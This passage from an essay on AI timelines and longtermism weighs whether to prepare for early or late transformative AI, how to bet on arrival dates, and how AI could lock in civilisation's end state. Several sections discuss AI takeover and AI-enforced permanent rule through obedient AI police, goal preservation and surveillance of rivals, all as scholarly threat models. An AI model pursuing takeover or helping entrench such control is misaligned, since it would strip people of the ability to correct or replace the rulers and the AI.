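Among the first three rows, the preparation that works in both cases is best or nearly best throughout, although it is never the best choice once the date is known. The last row represents an argument from a commenter on *Broad Timelines*, who thinks most people should focus on short timelines. The commenter gives full automation of AI research about a 25% chance within two and a half years, and expects work aimed at an early date to stay useful if AI comes late, more than work aimed at a late date would if AI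 comes early. On these numbers, work aimed at an early date is the best choice at a 28.5% chance of early AI if it keeps a fifth of its value when AI comes late.

Ord replies that slow projects can have far larger effects. He gives transformative AI about a one in five chance of arriving within five years, so a project that needs five years keeps 80% of its expected value. To be worth choosing over a quick project, it would have to do at least 1.25 times as much good. Someone who puts the chance at 80% would need it to do five times as much good, and Ord thinks some projects meet even that standard. His examples include Giving What We Can, a charity pledge organisation he co-founded in 2009, which now has more than 10,000 members. But successful projects are easier to remember than failed ones, so his examples probably overstate what a typical five-year project achieves.

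Mowshowitz calls a plan bad if it needs more time than the arrival of transformative AI in 2027 would allow, and also if it counts on the crucial events happening in 2027 and has no fallback. Wiblin reports that Ord would apply this test to society as a whole, so people can specialise, with some preparing for next year and others for the 2040s, as long as somebody covers each period. A graduate student can therefore reasonably start a five-year project that an early arrival would ruin, but a government can't leave preparing for an early arrival to someone else.

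Mowshowitz says he hasn't seen any plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if someone built it in 2027. If he is right, no amount of hedging would be enough for superintelligence that early, and the most valuable preparation may be delaying it. Another commenter on Ord's essay similarly complained that people do too much research on making AI safe and too little work on gaining the time to finish that research.

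### Bets on the date

If a forecaster claims a 50% chance but refuses a bet at generous odds, people have reason to doubt that she means it. Bets also require both sides to specify exactly what would count as winning, which is why Marcus attached a list of tests to the $100,000 bet he offered Musk.

An ordinary bet is a poor deal for someone who expects superintelligence soon, because by the time she wins, money may be worthless or she may be dead. She should want to be paid first. Suppose a sceptic gives her $1,000 now, and she repays a larger sum at the start of 2028 if TED-AI hasn't arrived. Ignoring interest, a sceptic who thinks TED-AI has a 5% chance of arriving by then breaks even at a repayment of $1,053. If she thinks the chance is 50%, she breaks even at $2,000, so both should welcome a repayment of $1,500.

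But a bank might lend her $1,000 at 10% a year, and she would owe about $1,110 by then. If she thinks money won't matter once TED-AI arrives, the bank's offer is still cheaper. She can turn down the sceptic's $1,500 and still be sincere about her forecast, unless she has already borrowed all that banks will lend her.

The odds someone accepts on a bet should also match their forecast. Alexander puts a 25% chance on the capability arriving by 2027 and a 25% chance on adoption within three years. If the two are independent, the chance that AI reaches half of knowledge jobs by about 2030 in this way is one in sixteen. The full chance is somewhat higher, because the capability could arrive in 2028 and spread faster. Someone with these views should refuse an even bet that AI will reach that share by 2030 and ask for odds of nearly 15 to 1.

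## How the question of a lasting end state depends on the date

Some people care about the date because they think the arrival of transformative AI could settle the shape of civilisation for millions of years. An attractor state is a state of civilisation that tends to last for a very long time once reached. Asking about one means asking whether civilisation will settle into a lasting state, which state that will be, and whether present choices can affect it. Civilisation could have an attractor state that nobody can do anything about, as it would if every route led to extinction.

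### What it takes for an effect to last

The idea of a lasting end state comes from a debate about whether we can do anything useful for the distant future. In *The case for strong longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) argue that effects on the far future are the most important feature of today's most important decisions. They treat history as a path through the space of all conditions the world could be in at a single moment. A "persistent state" is a region of this space where the path, once inside, can be expected to stay for an extremely long time. An earlier draft of the paper used the term "attractor states".

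A region can contain many different conditions, so a persistent state may include a lot of change. An empire that lasted a million years could have good and bad harvests, popular and unpopular laws, and thousands of rulers.

People can affect the far future only if the world could soon end up in any of at least two persistent states that differ in value, and they can act to change the odds. The effect then lasts as long as the state does.

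The obvious worry is that effects wash out. Tarsney (2020), in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, calls one version of this worry "weak attractors". A campaign might make just political institutions more likely a century from now and still make almost no difference to whether they exist in a million years, because later events could create or destroy them regardless. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of his paper calls such events "exogenous nullifying events". If they occur at a constant rate of r a year, and an action changed the probability of a state by p, the difference that remains after t years is

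p × e^(−rt)

The table gives the share of the original difference that remains.

| Average time between nullifying events | After 1,000 years | After 10,000 years | After 100,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 0.005% | practically none | practically none |
| 7,400 years | 87% | 26% | 0.0001% |
| 1 million years | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

The middle row is roughly the break-even point in Tarsney's published version, *The epistemic challenge to longtermism*. He compares spending $1 million on public health, which buys about 10,000 years of healthy life, with spending it on preventing human extinction. If civilisation goes on to settle space, preventing extinction does more good on average as long as nullifying events are rarer than about one in 7,400 years. A state therefore doesn't have to be permanent to matter a lot. But Tarsney assumes the money raises humanity's chance of survival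 by only about 2 in 100 trillion. He concludes that the case for focusing on the far future may depend on being willing to act on tiny probabilities of enormous benefits.

An effect can also last without an attractor. Tarsney imagines a society whose moral values drift at random and are as likely to improve as to get worse. Improving them by one step today leaves them, on average, one step better at every later time than they would otherwise have been, even though no particular state persists.

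Lock-in is the process by which values, institutions or power become practically impossible to change. That definition leaves out rulers who could change their society but never will, so Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, in *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In*, instead define lock-in as the moment when people go from being notably unsure how a feature of the long-run future will turn out to being much surer. MacAskill prefers the term "persistent path-dependence" in his 2025 Forethought essay of that name. He uses it for an effect that could easily not have happened, that lasts for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and that predictably changes how good the future is.

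### Five possible end states

Extinction is the clearest example, because the chance of humans evolving again is tiny. But another civilisation might replace ours. MacAskill gives a better than even chance that another species would eventually build one if most other mammals survived. If no life on Earth did so, he gives about an even chance that aliens would settle this part of the universe. On those numbers, the chance that no civilisation would replace ours is only about a quarter. If the replacements would be as good as we are, preventing extinction is worth about 75% less to the far future than it would be if nothing could replace us.

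An AI that took over would probably build its own civilisation. Greaves and MacAskill think its control could last as long as civilisation does. Whether this would be worse than human rule is a separate judgement. Someone who thinks we can't predict which civilisations would be better has no grounds for calling a takeover bad for the far future, though it could still be terrible for everyone alive at the time.

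As an example of permanent rule by one group, Greaves and MacAskill describe an authoritarian country that builds superintelligence first and uses it to dominate the world. AI police could prevent rebellions, and an AI army would never stage a coup. The leader could then pass control to an AI that shares his goals, or to a digital copy of himself. This state is less certain to last than extinction, because a dictator might later give up power or change his mind. But MacAskill thinks a dictator would be less likely to examine his views, because he never has to justify them to anyone who disagrees.

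Values can also outlast any particular ruler, and MacAskill considers this much more important than whether one regime survives. This could happen without a dictator, because once people can choose what new minds will want, each generation could pass on its moral views unchanged. If moral progress happens partly because children grow up without their parents' convictions, it would stop at whatever views were popular at the time.

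A society that keeps revising itself counts as an attractor state only if something keeps it open to change. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance each year that some group permanently imposes its values. The chance that the society is still open is then 37% after 1,000 years and about 0.005% after 10,000. Finnveden and colleagues use this reasoning, without the numbers, to argue that societies should be expected to stabilise eventually. The argument fails if the yearly chance falls fast enough, but making lock-in permanently unlikely would itself lock in one important feature of the society. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that it might be good to build institutions that only a few approved processes, such as voting or moral reflection, can change.

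### How AI could hold a state in place

Many rulers have wanted their order to last forever. The pharaoh Akhenaten tried to end the worship of every Egyptian god except one, but the old religion gradually returned after he died. Finnveden and colleagues list four things that have brought down governments: foreign intervention, ageing and death, social or technological change that favours new values, and rebellion.

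It is unclear how much each of these mattered. The economist Bryan Caplan thinks the death of leaders was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. But the researcher Anders Sandberg's analysis indicates that the average dictator would have ruled for only four more years without ageing. If Sandberg is right, immortality alone would do little to make a regime permanent.

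Finnveden and colleagues argue that AGI could remove all four causes. It could preserve a ruler's goals exactly. A written constitution lasts, but people disagree about how it applies to new situations. An AI that understands the constitution could be asked about cases the founders never imagined. Computers could keep many copies of the AI and correct any that differ. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to rule on the US Constitution.

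AI could then carry out those goals without relying on people, who always have some wishes of their own. But an AI has to learn to cope with a changing world, and learning could change its goals. The institution could guard against this by restarting an original copy for important decisions, or by having many AIs with different experiences vote. If each of five AIs independently misjudges a case 10% of the time, the majority gets it wrong less than 1% of the time. Voting doesn't help if learning pushes them all in the same direction. In that case, a cautious institution could shield its AIs from whatever ideas change their goals, even if that meant ending progress in philosophy.

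Finally, an institution that already dominated the world could use AI to watch everyone else and stop them from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival power or leaving to settle space. It could also survive natural disasters by keeping copies of everything it needs in many places.

The authors call the arguments about preserving goals and fending off threats solid, but are less certain that AI's goals can be kept stable. Leaving aside aliens, they think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years. They are especially confident that one could remain stable for millions of years on Earth, because a society willing to give up growth and new technology would have little reason to change. They say much less about whether anyone will create such a society than about whether it is possible.

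MacAskill thinks someone would probably try to make their power permanent, because people in power have so often tried to keep it. They wouldn't need all the technology at once. A government that could secure its position for ten years might use that time to secure the next 20 years, and then use those to secure the next 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

A government could last much longer if each period is twice as long as the one before. Suppose it has a 10% chance of losing power in each period. It then has a 12% chance of still being in power after 20 periods, which total more than 10 million years. If the chance of losing power also halves each period, the government has about an 81% chance of lasting indefinitely. These numbers are invented, and real governments might not survive the first few periods.

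MacAskill expects the variance in the future's value, a measure of how much is still undecided, to fall by about a third this century. He attributes most of that fall to causes other than extinction or AI takeover. The estimate is a personal judgement, and he says he isn't confident that the events behind it will happen.

### Reasons to doubt lock-in

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, has argued that this could be the most important century in history. In *Weak point in “most important century”*, he names lock-in as one of the two weakest parts of his case. He agrees that technology could eliminate ageing, internal disorder and natural disasters as causes of change. But he thinks it is less clear that technology would eliminate competition between societies, an objection the blog Overcoming Bias had raised. A government could completely control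 its own people and still face attack from another government.

Karnofsky describes several ways competition might end. The first developer of AI that automates science could gain a lead over everyone else equivalent to centuries of progress. The major powers could divide up the galaxy and agree not to attack each other, or settlements in space might be easier to defend than to attack. None of these is certain, and the powers would need a way to enforce their agreement.

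Continued competition could also produce an attractor state that nobody chose. If the most aggressive and hardest-working digital minds keep winning, they may end up populating most of the galaxy. A reader of Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, MacAskill's summary of his essay, objected that if immortal institutions with different values fight, natural selection might operate among them, and the future would be no more fixed than the course of evolution. That may be true of the details, but Karnofsky thinks the general character of such a future would be predictable.

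Distance also limits control. The far edge of the Milky Way's disk is at least 130,000 light years away, so a ruler on Earth who sent an order there would wait at least 260,000 years for a reply. A galactic empire would therefore have to send its goals out with the first ships and rely on AI to preserve them. Finnveden and colleagues count the departure of independent groups in different directions as a lock-in event because it could make central control permanently impossible, though it would leave open what each group does.

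Division could still be very stable. MacAskill suggests that if star systems are much easier to defend than to attack, whoever claims them first could keep them indefinitely. He calculates that minutes or hours of the Sun's total output would probably be enough to send small craft to every star system in the galaxy and to other galaxies. But nobody knows whether defence would have such an advantage. Castles and trenches gave defenders an advantage only until attackers developed new weapons.

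Readers of Tarsney's paper have disagreed about what it implies for political lock-in. In the forum discussion *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism (Tarsney, 2020)*, one reader thought the paper slightly weakened the case for preventing lock-in of a bad government or bad values. Another replied that lock-in implies persistence, which is true by definition but doesn't settle whether a particular bad government would be locked in or would fall after 200 years.

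Even if lock-in is possible, people may not be able to steer it well. In *On the prospects of longtermism*, Persson and Savulescu (2024) accept that values could lock in, but doubt that those values would include concern for the distant future while people still favour themselves and those close to them. They also argue that harming is easier than benefiting, so the accidental effects of our actions are more likely to be bad.

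### What an early or late date changes

The case for lock-in doesn't depend on transformative AI arriving around 2027. In his 2025 summary, MacAskill put the chance of an intelligence explosion starting within ten years at a little over one in three, and his argument requires only that AGI arrive this century. If AI makes lock-in possible, it would probably do so whether it arrived in 2027 or 2047. The date matters more for which state civilisation settles into and whether people working today can influence it.

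Forethought's rough research note *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) recommends separating the probability of a date from "leverage", the good a given strategy would be expected to do if AI arrived then. A date can deserve attention because it is likely or because work aimed at it would do an unusual amount of good.

The date partly determines who is in power when transformative AI arrives. MacAskill expects even a small lead to become decisive in an intelligence explosion, so an early date favours whoever is ahead now. In his Forethought essay arguing for broad forecasts, Ord writes that if it arrives in 2028, the American president and the major companies will probably be the same as today. He guesses that this would resemble *AI 2027*, with a company recklessly automating its own research. By 2035, he suggests, China might have invaded Taiwan and cut the West off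 from its biggest source of chips. Unemployment might have reached double digits, which could make much stricter regulation possible. The date could therefore change who shapes the long-run future, but we can't infer that the later leaders would be better.

A later date also gives people more time to work on alignment, which means making AI reliably pursue the goals its developers intend. Finnveden and colleagues suspect that people could solve alignment with enough time and effort. Institutions also take time to build. Ord says he didn't know what Allan Dafoe meant by "AI governance" when they met ten years ago, and it is now a field with hundreds of practitioners.

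But reliable alignment would also let a small group build an AI police force that never disobeys. Finnveden and colleagues list the ability to align AI with any goal among the conditions that could stabilise the world's values without much deliberate effort. This suggests that a later date might lower the risk of AI takeover while raising the risk of permanent rule by a few people. Suppose seven more years cut the chance of a takeover from 30% to 15% but raised the chance of a permanent dictatorship from 10% to 18%. The total risk would fall by only 7 percentage points, from 40% to 33%, compared with a 15-point fall in takeover risk. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why progress on alignment needs to go with limits on who controls AI.

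The date may also affect how good the future would be without a takeover. *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage*, the Effective Altruism Forum's version of the Forethought note, calls this consideration neglected and says that two factors affect it in opposite ways.

The date also affects how many chances remain to influence the end state. Greaves and MacAskill suggest that a society unsure how to help the far future could fund research on the question or save money until a good opportunity appears. At a return of 5% a year, savings grow by 16% in three years and more than fourfold in 30. If lock-in is three years away, waiting gains little and risks missing the last opportunity. If it is 30 years away, people who save will have more money and should know more about how to spend it.

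The last chance could also come before transformative AI. MacAskill thinks groups may already be able to reach lock-in escape velocity by gaining power now and using it to secure more later. He considers it possible that the American founders did this, if the United States wins the race to superintelligence and builds AI institutions on their liberal ideas. An early date for AI would then be less of a turning point, because people might already have made the important choices.

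By contrast, Finnveden and colleagues describe how a group could make society more stable little by little while deciding over centuries what to preserve. There might then never be a clear moment of lock-in, and people who missed the arrival of transformative AI would still have many chances to influence the outcome.

### A six-year project under three forecasts

An example with invented numbers shows how these considerations affect a choice. Someone starting in January 2027 can choose a six-year project, such as founding a new research field, or a one-year project, such as writing an emergency plan. The six-year project is worth 10 and the one-year project is worth 4, but only if they finish before transformative AI arrives. Otherwise they are worth nothing.

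| Transformative AI arrives | Early forecast | Late forecast | Equal mixture of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| In 2027 | 30% | 2% | 16% |
| 2028 to 2032 | 50% | 18% | 34% |
| 2033 or later | 20% | 80% | 50% |

The expected value of the six-year project is 10 times the chance that AI arrives in 2033 or later, and that of the one-year project is 4 times the chance that AI arrives in 2028 or later. The first two rows below give these values, and the others change one assumption.

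| Project | Early forecast | Late forecast | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six years | 2.0 | 8.0 | 5.0 |
| One year | 2.8 | 3.9 | 3.4 |
| One year, worth twice as much if AI arrives from 2028 to 2032 | 4.8 | 4.6 | 4.7 |
| Six years, worth half as much if AI arrives first | 6.0 | 9.0 | 7.5 |
| One year, worth half as much if AI arrives first | 3.4 | 4.0 | 3.7 |

On the original assumptions, the one-year project is better under the early forecast and the six-year project is better under the other two. Someone who accepts the mixture should therefore choose the six-year project, even though it has only an even chance of finishing in time.

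Ord points out that AI safety and governance are probably more neglected now than they will be later, so each extra piece of work is more valuable now. The third row allows for this leverage by doubling the one-year project's value for an arrival between 2028 and 2032, which makes the two projects nearly equal under the mixture.

The last two rows matter most for attractor states. The deadline for influencing the far future is the date of lock-in, which none of the 2027 forecasts predicts. If lock-in comes well after transformative AI, a project that finishes between the two can still affect the outcome. If the six-year project keeps half its value in that case, it is the better choice under all three forecasts. But half may be optimistic, because AI could make much of the work obsolete or leave the people who did it with no say.

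A commenter on Ord's essay considered the claims that work on improving a surviving civilisation has more leverage if AI arrives later, and that much of today's effort should go into it. The commenter disagreed with both but was very uncertain.

### When the date matters less

Finnveden and colleagues set out five views of the long-run future. The right-hand column below is an inference from those views.

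| View | What the date of transformative AI changes |
|---|---|
| Humanity will almost certainly die out within a million years | how soon the end comes |
| Evolution will push intelligent life towards maximum reproduction | how soon that happens |
| Moral reflection will lead intelligent life to one particular goal | how soon that happens |
| The future will never become predictable | the near future, with effects that fade |
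| Civilisation could settle into many different states, depending on early events | which state it settles into, and when |

They argue for the last view. They think a permanently unpredictable future is unlikely, but accept that someone could reasonably consider any of the first three probable.

If all paths converge on the same state, a delay changes only when it arrives. Seven years is less than a hundred-millionth of the billion years for which Earth may remain habitable. The date matters more under a less extreme version of convergence. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* discusses "Dichotomy", the view that the future will almost certainly be either nearly worthless or worth some particular very large amount. Someone who accepts this view should care about the date only to the extent that it changes the chance of the good outcome. MacAskill thinks even futures run by humans could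 differ dramatically in value, which would make it important who is in charge.

If lock-in never comes, the date makes little difference to the far future. With a nullifying event every century on average, half the difference between an arrival in 2027 and one in 2035 would be gone within 70 years. Karnofsky replies that this century could still be humanity's last chance to shape the change from a world run by people to one run by something very different. That is a good reason to take the date seriously, but it doesn't show that the effects would last millions of years.

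A later date helps only if people use the extra time well. Ord worries that American export controls on chips could backfire by giving China a reason to build its own chip industry, which would have had 13 years to improve by 2035. He also expects that people who warned about AI might lose influence if years passed without the effects they had predicted. They could then be ignored when the danger was greatest.

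Delay also leaves people exposed to other dangers for longer. Greaves and MacAskill use an estimate of about 1 in 22,000 for the chance that a pandemic causes human extinction in the next 100 years, which is roughly 1 in 300,000 over seven years. A delay that lowered the risk of an AI catastrophe by even one percentage point would easily outweigh that. The most pessimistic academic estimate Tarsney knows of is Martin Rees's, from 2003, which gives humanity an even chance of surviving the century. At that rate, seven years carry a risk of nearly 5%. Part of that risk may come from AI itself, and some of the rest would remain after AI arrived, so waiting would add less risk than that. But someone as pessimistic as Rees would still need to expect a good deal of progress in those seven years to prefer the later date.
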